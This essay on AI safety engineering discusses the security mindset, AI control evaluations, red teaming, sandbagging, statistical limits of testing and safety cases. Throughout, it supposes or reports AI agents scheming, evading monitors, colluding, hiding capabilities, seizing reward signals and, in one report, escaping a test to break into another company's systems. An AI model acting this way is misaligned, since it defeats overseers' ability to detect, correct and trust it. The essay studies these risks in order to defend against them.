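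The other case is Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its designers added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the machine's wheels for another round of scrambling. This made the machine more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encoded as itself. Codebreakers could slide a guessed phrase along a message and discard every position where any of its letters lined up with the same letter in the message. With a phrase of 20 letters, that would rule out more than half of the wrong positions before any harder work began. The reflector is not a perfect example of a failed safeguard, because it also let operators encrypt and decrypt with the same settings. But it shows that an extra step can weaken a system even when it looks like more protection.

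Examples like these are why Yudkowsky demands a primary defence that designers can expect to hold. He doesn't always favour simplicity, though, and Coral says that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

Partway through the dialogue, Yudkowsky steps out of character to apply this to AI. If developers leave a system running overnight and it might improve itself, they could guess that it won't improve very fast, or they could make it stop after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has approved what happened. The second design doesn't depend on that guess. For the same reason, he wants operators to approve new capabilities before the system uses them, rather than rely on someone pressing a stop button in time. In the coding example, the access restrictions are closer to this approach than the monitor is, because they permit only what the task needs, while the monitor has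 to recognise each harmful action as it happens.

He goes further and says that an AI system should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. By that standard, a scheming agent behind excellent safeguards is already a design failure, because the safeguards prevent harm only as long as the agent hasn't found a way through them. AI control is meant for this situation, since developers can't be sure that their agent isn't searching for a way through.

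Needing a primary defence doesn't mean that one is available. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety and that the field will need defence in depth. If that is right, developers can't currently follow Yudkowsky's advice, even if it is good. His warning about the twenty codes would still apply to what they build instead.

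### Selection without malice

The argument doesn't need a model with hostile aims. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant made it without one in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). Optimisation here means searching through many options and keeping the one that scores best. Garrabrant's first example is a million random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A number picked at random has only about a 0.003% chance of being above 4, but the largest of the million is almost certain to be, because it was chosen for its size.

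In another example, the task is to pick the number furthest from 0.499 out of a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The answer will almost certainly be very close to 1. If 0.499 is changed to 0.501, the answer will almost certainly be very close to 0. With only ten numbers to choose from, the same change would rarely affect the answer. So a small error in what the designers ask for can be harmless when the search is weak but reverse the result when it is strong.

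The coding company could run into this even if its agent isn't trying to get faulty work past the tests. Suppose one in every 1,000 program changes the agent writes has a fault that happens to make the company's automated tests give it full marks, while changes without the fault always fall just short. If the company uses the first change the agent writes, it gets a faulty one 0.1% of the time. If it generates 1,000 changes and selects the one with the highest score, it gets a faulty one 63% of the time. With 5,000 changes, that rises to over 99%.

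Yudkowsky gives a more extreme case, a theoretical design for a general AI called AIXI. Its only goal is to make a reward signal as large as possible. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the system to do what they wanted. Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. Yudkowsky says this wouldn't be a malfunction, because it is what the design specifies. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, and we can't use it to predict how a trained neural network will behave. But it does show that a system can work against its makers without a bug or any ill will.

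Some of Garrabrant's readers pointed out an important limit to this argument. Selection makes a rare failure more likely only if the failure scores well. If the faulty program changes had done worse in the company's tests, choosing the best of 1,000 would have nearly eliminated them. The danger therefore lies in gaps in the safeguards that also help the system do better on whatever measure it is pursuing. Training an agent to avoid the monitor's alarms would reward the use of such gaps, because an agent can avoid alarms either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

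Garrabrant calls certainty an impossibly high standard, and he accepts ordinary evidence where nothing is selecting for exceptions. His example is the number 82,000, which contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved that 1 is the largest number that does so in every base from 2 to 6, but a rough probability argument makes a larger one very unlikely, and a check of all numbers up to 2,000 digits found none. Garrabrant would rather bet the world that no such number exists than accept a 1% chance of destroying the world. He would also accept experiments and estimates for an asteroid or a plague, but for advanced AI he wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets.

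### Is a trained model an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, thinks computer security is the wrong model for training an AI system. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a rocket or a cryptographic system. Randomly doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank would make the rocket explode, while deep learning systems have often improved as developers made them bigger. He says people should therefore be slow to apply intuitions from other fields to machine learning.

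Pope's main argument is that training a model, unlike defending against attackers, involves no adversary. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn what gets through and switch to it. A training method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time doesn't lose effectiveness this way, because the training algorithm doesn't change to counter it. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a full solution.

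Pope recognises that people attack AI models after release, and notes that ChatGPT kept to its intended behaviour in most ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever user. Determined testers have also defeated stacked filters against misuse, which fits the warning from Bengio and colleagues that monitors can be unreliable against attacks designed to make them fail. But Pope stresses that these attacks come from users, and that ChatGPT wasn't trying to break its own rules. He adds that people aren't perfectly robust either. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, but decent people try to avoid situations that would push them to that point. A model with good values might also try to avoid situations that would make it misbehave.

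This is a strong argument about training, but it only partly applies to the safeguards. Pope accepts that a bad enough training failure would produce an adversary, the misaligned model. Yudkowsky, who argues the other side, concedes almost the same thing. He writes that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but that this is "a large 'if'". The company's monitor, reviewer and access limits are mainly for cases where something has gone wrong. To judge how well they would work against a scheming agent, the company has to assume that it has one, even if it thinks this is unlikely.

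Pope's 99% is also ambiguous. If it means one training run in a hundred produces a model with harmful aims, a company that trains 20 models has an 18% chance of producing at least one, and every copy of that model will have the same aims. If instead it means each model behaves well in 99% of situations, the risk depends on whether the model avoids the other 1%, ignores it or seeks it out.

Defenders of the security mindset agree that the training algorithm is neutral, but they describe it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may be adversarial. They think few combinations of training data and scoring rules lead to a model with the right aims, so developers need to think like security engineers when they choose the data and rules. Pope thinks the range of likely outcomes is much narrower and friendlier, partly because developers train models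 largely on human writing. Neither the googol of bad inputs nor the twenty codes can settle this disagreement, because it is about what training produces.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint about this style of argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to people who think their work is dangerous. They say that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint applies in part to the password dialogue, because an invented conversation can't show that a given AI model will look for gaps in its safeguards. But the claim that a search finds rare failures more often than chance does is ordinary probability and doesn't depend on the story.

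### When it is enough to fix problems as they appear

Other critics say that the demand for deep security ignores how well ordinary precautions work. They point to the online payments company PayPal, whose founders didn't foresee that fraud would be a serious problem. The company succeeded largely because it got good at fighting fraud, responding to intelligent attackers as they adapted to its defences.

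Yudkowsky's sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, contains a fairly good answer. Coral agrees that fixing bugs as they show up is often a better use of limited resources, provided the software doesn't destroy anything important when it fails. She then considers a start-up that plans to send out drones to buy and sell goods. Amber says no when Coral asks whether the drones carry only a limited part of the company's money on any day, whether the company could repay every customer if it lost everything in transit, and whether somebody checks paper receipts daily to catch problems in time.

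Payment fraud comes much closer to passing these tests. A company can cap the size of a transaction, refund a customer and spot the missing money when it reconciles its accounts. Each fraud it finds also shows it what to fix. Some of the coding agent's mistakes are similar, such as a change that breaks a web page, which the company can undo in minutes. A leaked password or a flaw that customers have already installed is different, because the damage may be done by the time anyone notices. If the agent is scheming, it also has a reason to hide its failures, and the company would learn nothing from the ones it hid.

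Some critics make a similar argument from human behaviour. People keep one another in check fairly well without understanding how brains work, even though people often look for gaps. Perhaps developers could do the same with AI systems, and smaller failures would reveal new dangers before larger ones happened. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that a dishonest employee can do only limited harm, while they expect a failure with a superhuman system to be far worse. This reply is weaker for a coding agent of roughly human ability, so the human comparison is more useful for today's systems than for the ones Yudkowsky is mainly worried about.

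A third criticism, a technical one, concerns Coral's claim in the sequel that everything an attacker can reach has to be robust, along with everything those parts interact with. Critics offer the operating system Qubes as a counterexample. It keeps programs in separate compartments, so to a first approximation only the software that separates them has to be correct. If the critics are right, Coral exaggerates how much of a system has to be secure. But the example also supports her main point, because Qubes's security relies heavily on one component that people have tried to make trustworthy.

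### What a failed attempt costs

The intern with the twenty codes has the coded message on his desk, so he can try as many ideas as he likes without anyone finding out when one fails. A coding agent has to make its attempts where the monitor and the reviewer can see them, and a failed attempt may expose the agent. Proponents of AI control can therefore answer Yudkowsky that a model risks being caught when it searches for gaps.

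Suppose that each attempt by the agent has a 1% chance of success. When an attempt fails, there is a 30% chance that the company catches the agent and stops it for good. Otherwise nobody notices and the agent tries again. If it could go on trying without any risk of capture, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and would almost certainly succeed in the end. With the risk of capture, let P be the chance that it ever succeeds. It succeeds at once with probability 0.01, and with probability 0.99 × 0.7 it fails unnoticed and is back where it started:

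P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.7 × P

Solving this gives P = 0.01 / 0.307, or about 3.3%. On average, the agent gets just over three attempts before it succeeds or is captured. The result doesn't depend on whether the agent is afraid of capture, since capture ends the series either way.

A safeguard with only a 30% chance of noticing a failed attempt reduces the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to 3.3%. Yudkowsky's example of the kilobyte input leaves this out because the attacker can submit bad guesses forever. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) makes the general point that even a layer unlikely to stop an attack can delay the attacker, raise the alarm and use up the attacker's resources.

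The calculation holds only if the company acts on what it catches. If it blocks the action but lets the agent carry on, the agent will eventually succeed. The company might also mistake an attack for an honest error, since coding agents make plenty of those. If it dismisses half of the attempts it catches, the agent's chance of success rises from 3.3% to 6.3%. Restarting the agent doesn't help either, because a fresh copy of the same model presumably has the same aims. If each copy runs until it succeeds or the company stops it, ten copies would have a 28% chance of at least one success, and a hundred would have a 96% chance. To keep the chance at 3.3%, the company has to stop every copy as soon as it catches one, which could mean shutting down a product that many people rely on.

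The chance of success may not stay at 1% either, because an agent could learn from its failures. If the chance doubled after each unnoticed failure, the overall chance of success would be about 19%. The agent could also learn a good deal without risk by observing which of its ordinary actions the monitor blocks. If it waits until it recognises one of the hard actions that get past the three similar layers 75% of the time, it has a 91% chance of succeeding before capture and will usually need only one attempt.

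This is why OscarD doubts that adding weak layers helps against a sufficiently capable attacker. Such an attacker may get past any number of them with very little extra effort. Government hackers who knew of flaws that nobody else had found, for instance, could get through any amount of consumer antivirus software and firewalls. OscarD would prefer one very secure layer in that case, and for a superhuman AI system would want a strong and fairly simple argument for its safety, with every step open to checking by people. But OscarD admits that such arguments are hard to come by and could contain a mistake, and that weaker layers remain useful if their failures are not closely correlated.

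So the control reply works best against an agent that has to proceed by trial and error, makes visible mistakes and can't distinguish a good opening from a bad one. The company can't tell from the 1% and 30% figures whether its agent is like this, because both are assumptions about how the agent would behave if it were trying to get past the safeguards. To estimate them, the company needs a red team that can recognise an opening as well as the agent could.

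## How adversarial testing is meant to bound the risk from an opaque model

A scheming agent that knew where the gaps were would get past the coding company's three checks far more often than their average miss rates suggest. Proponents of AI control think the company can estimate how often by having someone else attack the checks first. The argument that Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research make has roughly four steps:

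1. Assume that the agent is scheming, even if that seems unlikely.
2. Set aside what the agent wants, and ask only what it is able to do against the safeguards the company plans to use.
3. Have a red team that is at least as good as the agent at finding attacks look for ways through, and count how often its attacks succeed.
4. Infer that the agent would do no better.

A control evaluation is a test built on this argument. The red team plays the scheming agent and attacks the real monitor, reviewer and access restrictions. The company then estimates how likely an unacceptable outcome would be if the agent used the best attacks the team had found. Catching the agent during an attempt counts as a success for the safeguards, since the agent may not get another chance after a failed attempt. If every step of the argument holds, the agent's success rate is no higher than the red team's.

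### Why ability is easier to measure than motive

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is scheming, and runs a long series of tests of its behavior. An honest agent always passes, while a scheming agent passes 95% of the time. If the agent passes, the chance that it is scheming falls from 10% to about 9.5%, so the company has learned almost nothing.

Now suppose the company tests its safeguards instead. It thinks there is a 50% chance that they stop every attack of a certain kind and a 50% chance that they let one in 100 through. The red team makes 300 such attacks and all of them fail. Safeguards that let one in 100 through would stop all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the chance that the company has such safeguards falls from 50% to about 5%. This test is more informative because the red team is trying to make the safeguards fail, whereas a scheming agent in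 a behaviour test is trying to pass.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris have this difference in mind when they compare developers to a firm whose employees may have been bribed. The firm lists possible attackers, including employees, contractors and customers. For each, it tries to show that even their best plan would probably fail to break a specific rule, such as that the weights of its AI models never leave its servers. The firm can check what each employee has access to, even though it can't check their motives.

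The comparison is right about where evidence is easier to get, but it understates how hard the AI company's problem is. An employee has roughly the same abilities as the people who design the firm's security, and an AI model may not. Thousands of copies of one model may also share the same aims, while a firm rarely has to worry that all its staff are working against it together. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that scheming models might be very powerful collectively and might collude. They also compare AI developers to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which holds huge sums that many people would like to steal. Coinbase's attackers can switch to a new internet address each time it blocks them and can prepare for as long as they like. A supervised model can't do either as easily. Even so, Greenblatt and Shlegeris think AI developers probably face the harder problem overall.

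The company also has to decide which models to treat as possible schemers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris know of only one way to rule a model out with confidence today, which is to show that it isn't capable enough to scheme. Their example of such a model was GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. They would treat every model that might plausibly be scheming as though it were. In the coding example, this could include the monitor. If the monitor is about as capable as the agent, the evaluation has to allow for the two working together, and a 10% miss rate measured while the monitor was cooperating with the company would be of little use.

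### How good the red team has to be

If a red team weaker than the agent fails to get past the safeguards, the agent might still succeed. But a red team can find better attacks than the agent without being cleverer, because it works under much better conditions. Its members can spend weeks on a plan, use AI systems, and study the safeguards in detail. When an attack fails, they can learn from it and try another. The agent may have only a short time to think and an incomplete picture of the safeguards.

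Some of these advantages depend on the model's design. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect early powerful models to do most of their extended reasoning in ordinary language, which a monitor can read. They also expect developers to be able to limit the hidden notes one copy can leave for another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly says that monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning includes its intention to cheat. OpenAI says it tests for this during training and before deployment. If a later model could plan an attack at length without writing anything readable, the red team would lose much of its advantage in thinking time.

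Giving a red team more time doesn't help if an attack takes a skill that nobody on the team has. Greenblatt and Shlegeris give the example of a model writing innocent-looking code that triggers a flaw in the operating system in a way people couldn't work out. A red team couldn't invent this attack and would struggle to estimate how often it would work. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think early useful models probably won't be so far beyond people at hacking or persuasion, since the most useful work doesn't require it, but they list this among their main uncertainties. They were judging from the models of GPT-4's time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a reason to worry more about hacking, though it doesn't show that the agents' methods were beyond human understanding.

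*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets a slightly lower standard. It accepts that a red team won't think of every strategy, so developers have to argue that the team is "sufficiently competitive" with the model and with anyone misusing it. They might argue, for example, that the software tools people build around a model won't improve much before the next test, or that someone would notice if they did. This is more realistic than requiring the team to be at least as good as the agent, but it makes the ceiling higher and partly dependent on judgement. If developers judge that the agent might succeed three times as often as the red team, a measured ceiling of 1% becomes 3%.

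OpenAI can close the skill gap by using AI models as the attackers. It reports that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from its isolated research systems, cross security boundaries, or contact agents that should be out of reach. A copy of a model is likely to match its abilities more closely than any human team could. But a scheming model has a reason to report the minor weaknesses it finds and hide the serious ones.

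### Models that underperform on purpose

Any control evaluation that uses the real model can underestimate its ability, because the model may deliberately attack badly. Researchers call this sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) includes hiding true capabilities, as well as objectives, in its definition of scheming. Anthropic has sketched safety arguments for a model whose developers cannot rule out that it could sandbag their tests and undermine their monitoring. The second step of the control argument was to set motive aside, but motive still matters because the company can measure what the agent is able to do only if the agent tries.

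The main remedy is to train the model to attack. The red team supplies the strategy, and developers train a test copy of the model on examples of the relevant tasks done well. This training pushes the weights towards good performance whether or not that suits the model's aims, so deliberate failure should be hard to sustain if the model has the ability. Clymer and colleagues call training on worked examples the best current method for this purpose, and they regard continued failure afterwards as strong evidence of inability. That evidence covers only the strategies that the examples represent. The researchers consider failure after trial-and-error training less conclusive, partly because this method can reward only the successes a model produces, and a model that deliberately fails every time gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

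Redwood Research suggests some ways to estimate a model's ability without relying on its performance at the attack itself. Developers could test it on a harmless task that should be equally hard, extrapolate from the results of smaller models, or treat its performance on an easier task as an upper limit. None of these is conclusive. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry in particular about a model that can use an ability whenever it chooses, when developers could draw that ability out only with a very large amount of training. They expect training to work well enough on early models, though with "some serious concerns".

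Ability is easier to measure than motive, but a tester can't entirely separate the two. Measuring dangerous abilities can also be dangerous. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought this was probably not a substantial problem, because testers can often substitute harmless tasks. But the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. OpenAI concluded from the break-in that sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) isn't enough by itself to contain highly capable models, and that it should train its frontier models without live internet access.

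### When real use differs from the test

Even an ideal red team measures the safeguards only under the conditions of the test. Clymer and colleagues describe two problems this creates for arguments that a model will behave well. One is distribution shift, where the system's real environment differs from the test environment. The other is black swans, which are inputs too rare to appear in any test but common enough to turn up in use. Both problems also affect the checks around the model.

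Suppose the company's monitor fails badly on programs written in one obscure language, which appear in one session out of 10,000. A red team that picked 300 sessions at random would have a 3% chance of including one with such a program. If the agent handles 50,000 sessions a month, it will encounter about five of them, and a scheming agent could behave well until it reached one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to convert results from one environment into predictions for another. Control evaluations partly address this problem by using the actual model, the actual safeguards and realistic tasks, but the human reviewer's ordinary behavior is harder to reproduce. A reviewer who knows a red team is testing the system may read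 more carefully than one who hasn't seen an attack for six months. If the reviewer misses 10% of the attacks that reach review during the test but 30% in ordinary use, three times as many attacks will succeed, even though the agent and the software haven't changed.

OpenAI keeps a new model in a sandbox while researchers train and test it, then gives it to employees for practical work, and finally releases it to customers, whose computers it may operate. Because the model's access changes between stages, a red team's failure to get out of the research sandbox is weak evidence of what the same model could do from a customer's machine. OpenAI requires a new safety review at each stage.

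### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the red team is good enough, the agent isn't holding back, and the test matches real use. The red team makes 300 attacks and none succeeds. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller at any higher success rate. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no more than about 1%.

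After a clean run, the 95% ceiling is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one of the 300 attacks had succeeded, the ceiling would have been about 1.6%.

The 95% confidence level means that the method sets the ceiling too low at most about 5% of the time. If 20 companies had safeguards that each let through slightly more than 1% of attacks, and all 20 ran this test, we would expect about one to see no attacks get through and announce a ceiling that was too low.

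The ceiling also applies only to the kinds of attack that the red team sampled. Suppose the 300 trials were ten attempts at each of 30 strategies. The 1% ceiling then applies to an attacker who picks one of the 30 at random, but a scheming agent would pick the best. A strategy that worked one time in five would still have an 11% chance of failing in all ten of its trials. Based on its own ten trials, any single strategy has a ceiling of 26% at 95% confidence. The red team could instead use all 300 trials on the strategy it considers most promising, which would lower that strategy's ceiling to 1% but give no figure for the other 29.

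The team can't estimate the risk from a strategy that none of its members has thought of, no matter how many trials it runs. The company has to rely entirely on the claim that the agent wouldn't have thought of that strategy either.

### Why testing can't show that failures are extremely rare

Aviation and nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for longer and set much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. Observing that failure would take an average of over 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would still be far too little evidence for a confident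 estimate. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise says that testing can put a limit on the rate of dangerous failures, but in practice not one low enough for avionics.

AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, which NASA could rarely afford to do with flight hardware. Testing faster than real time also helps. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, but each input takes a tenth of a second to test, reaching the same target would take just 16 days. They doubt that many real systems are like this, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to judge whether each answer was right. Judging is easier in a control evaluation, since the red team knows which actions were attacks. But if each trial takes an hour to review, one human reviewer would need about a year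 and a half for 3,000 trials and more than 14 years for 30,000.

Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for what someone can learn from a system that hasn't failed yet. If an observer starts with no opinion about how reliable it is, and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore only an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more, the observer would need to have watched a billion failure-free hours already. An observer who wants a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must more or less believe, before the test starts, that the system will last a million. That belief needs separate grounds, such as a simple design or a small change to a design with a long record. Such grounds are hard to find for a new and opaque model.

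Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend alternating between testing and repair, so that each weakness the red team finds leads to better safeguards. This is sensible, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

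A red team improves on ordinary testing because it can search for a rare fault instead of waiting 5,000 years to run into it. However, repairs can introduce new faults. If the company changes its monitor after 300 clean trials, those trials were of a different system. And if it keeps adjusting the monitor until a fixed set of attacks stops working, a clean result on that set is weak evidence that the monitor will stop other attacks.

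The coding company can meet a less strict standard than aviation's. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, that regulators might accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a system's whole approval period. If there is a 10% chance that the agent is scheming, and a 1% chance that a scheming agent would cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 0.1%. So 300 clean trials might be enough, if each trial represented the agent's entire deployment and the company could trust the measured 1%.

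### From under 1% to between 5% and 20%

Greenblatt and Shlegeris write that if a control evaluation directly estimates less than a 1% chance of catastrophe from scheming models, the actual risk, if the models are scheming, "is probably more like 5% to 20%", because the evaluation itself may have failed. Assuming a 10% chance of scheming, the total risk would be between 0.5% and 2%, which is five to twenty times the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example.

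The range is given without a derivation and shouldn't be read as a measurement, but estimates like this are still worth having. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that decision-makers often have nothing better than imprecise, disputed probabilities from experts, and can't avoid using them when doing nothing is also a choice.

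Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how a small chance of error can have such a large effect. They point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

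Suppose the coding company's evaluation puts the risk at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the evaluation is invalid, perhaps because the agent held back or the red team overlooked a strategy. Suppose also that if the evaluation is invalid, a scheming agent has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, of which 5 percentage points come from the possibility that the evaluation is invalid. If the 50% figure stays the same, the range from 5% to 20% for total risk corresponds to an 8% to 39% chance that the evaluation is invalid.

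The 10% figure may not be too pessimistic. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For someone with no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a method would need eight successes out of eight to reach 90%. Even that record would be hard to build for control evaluations, because checking an evaluation means finding out how well a model that really was scheming did against the safeguards.

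The evaluation could also overestimate the risk, because the red team's plans may be better than any the agent could make. The control method also leaves out any protection from techniques that read a model's internals, even if some of them work. But a measured risk of 1% can be too high by at most one percentage point, while it can be too low by up to 99. Ord and colleagues make the same point about very low estimates in general, where almost any mistake that matters means the true risk is higher.

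### Careful safety arguments that were wrong

Ord and colleagues give several examples from fields that scientists understand much better than neural networks. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. The designers knew the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

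In another case, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into the same material. Physicists argued, in about 30 steps, that the chance was less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the physicists' upper limit for the risk.

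The safety case for the accelerator was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. The accelerator had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake hadn't hidden any danger, but the people who approved the accelerator couldn't have known that.

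According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist publicly put the chance that the larger accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, would produce a disastrous black hole even lower, at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. The paper argues that the probability of a mistake in the estimate is far higher than that. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) similarly complains that industry's expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to allow a system to operate "are so often wrong", and says human wickedness isn't the reason.

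Ord and colleagues use retractions in medical research to estimate a rough minimum for how often papers are flawed. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a minimum because many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. The range is much lower than the 10% in the coding example. But unlike the strange matter that physicists assessed, a scheming agent would have both a reason and some opportunity to make its own evaluation come out wrong.

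### Why more layers leave most of the risk in place

The company might respond to a total of 5.9% by adding safeguards. The table shows how much this helps compared with improving the evidence. All its figures are based on a 50% chance that a scheming agent causes a disaster if the safety argument is wrong.

| What the company does | Measured risk | Chance the argument is wrong | Total risk if the agent is scheming |
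|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1% | 10% | 5.9% |
| Adds layers until the measured risk falls tenfold | 0.1% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Adds layers until it falls a thousandfold | 0.001% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Makes the evaluation twice as trustworthy | 1% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Finds a second, independent argument | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |

New layers of safeguards reduce the risk measured by the evaluation. But most of the total risk comes from the possibility that the evaluation is invalid, and the company tested the new layers with the same evaluation. If the agent was holding back, the new layers stopped the same weak attacks as the old ones. If the red team overlooked a strategy, nobody tried it on the new layers either.

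A new layer might still stop the attack that everyone missed. If it did so half the time, the 5 percentage points would fall to 2.5. But the company couldn't learn this from an evaluation whose validity is in doubt. It would need a separate reason to believe that the layer would stop the attack.

Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can remove all doubt about itself, but they say a second, independent argument can reduce that doubt considerably. They credit a 2008 study of possible black holes at CERN with doing this. The study first argues that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. In case that is wrong, it argues that a black hole that didn't evaporate probably couldn't lose its electric charge, which it would have to do to be dangerous. In case that is wrong too, it uses the survival of very dense stars to show that the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth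 than the planet will last anyway.

In the last row of the table, two arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong are both wrong only 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent, an assumption that fails for stacked checks and can fail here too. A second red team from the same company, using the same AI models, would probably overlook many of the same strategies. An argument of a different kind, such as one based on how an access restriction works, is more likely to be wrong in different cases.

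### The control argument in a safety case

In other industries, the standard way to set out an argument like this is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues note that six industries in the United Kingdom use safety cases, and propose a version for AI.

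The coding company would first describe everything it wants to deploy, including the agent, the monitor and the people who review the alerts. It would then replace the vague claim that nothing terrible will happen with specific ones, such as "the agent will not leak customers' passwords". Next it would defend its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't access the model. It would then break the system into smaller parts and show that none of them is likely to cause one of the listed outcomes alone, and that they are unlikely to do so together.

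Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make for a model's safety into four kinds. The developer could argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards (inability), that it couldn't cause one with safeguards in place (control), or that it could cause one but reliably won't (trustworthiness). In the fourth kind, deference, the developer relies on the word of AI advisers that people have good reason to believe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in that order as models become more powerful. None of the 16 specific arguments they examine gets full marks for being practical, strong and applicable to very powerful systems.

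The control argument needs at least four claims to be true: the red team was good enough, the agent wasn't holding back, the test resembled real use, and there were enough trials of the right attacks. If the company is 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 19%. Assuming the same even odds of disaster as before if any claim is false, the total risk from a scheming agent is about 10%, in the middle of the range that Greenblatt and Shlegeris give. The risk would be lower if the claims tended to be false together, because the argument needs all of them to be true, whereas a stack of checks is weaker when its checks tend to fail together. If the four claims could only be false together, the chance of an invalid evaluation would be 5%.

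Because so much depends on these claims, Clymer and colleagues want someone to attack the argument as well as the safeguards. They recommend that regulators hear a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case. They also recommend that auditors keep checking the safety case after deployment and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. Ord and colleagues proposed a similar process for physics, in which one team makes an objective assessment, another tries to show that there is a danger, and the two repeatedly criticise each other's work.

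OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. In August 2026 it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold while it validated its safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop new complexity at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

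If the model might be scheming, it makes sense to ask for the documentation before training continues, because the model could act against its developers during training. Redwood Research recommends repeating control evaluations during training, for instance each time the computing power used quadruples. Each evaluation would then need a safety margin wide enough to cover the stronger model that exists just before the next evaluation.

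## How added layers can hide failures from the people who rely on them

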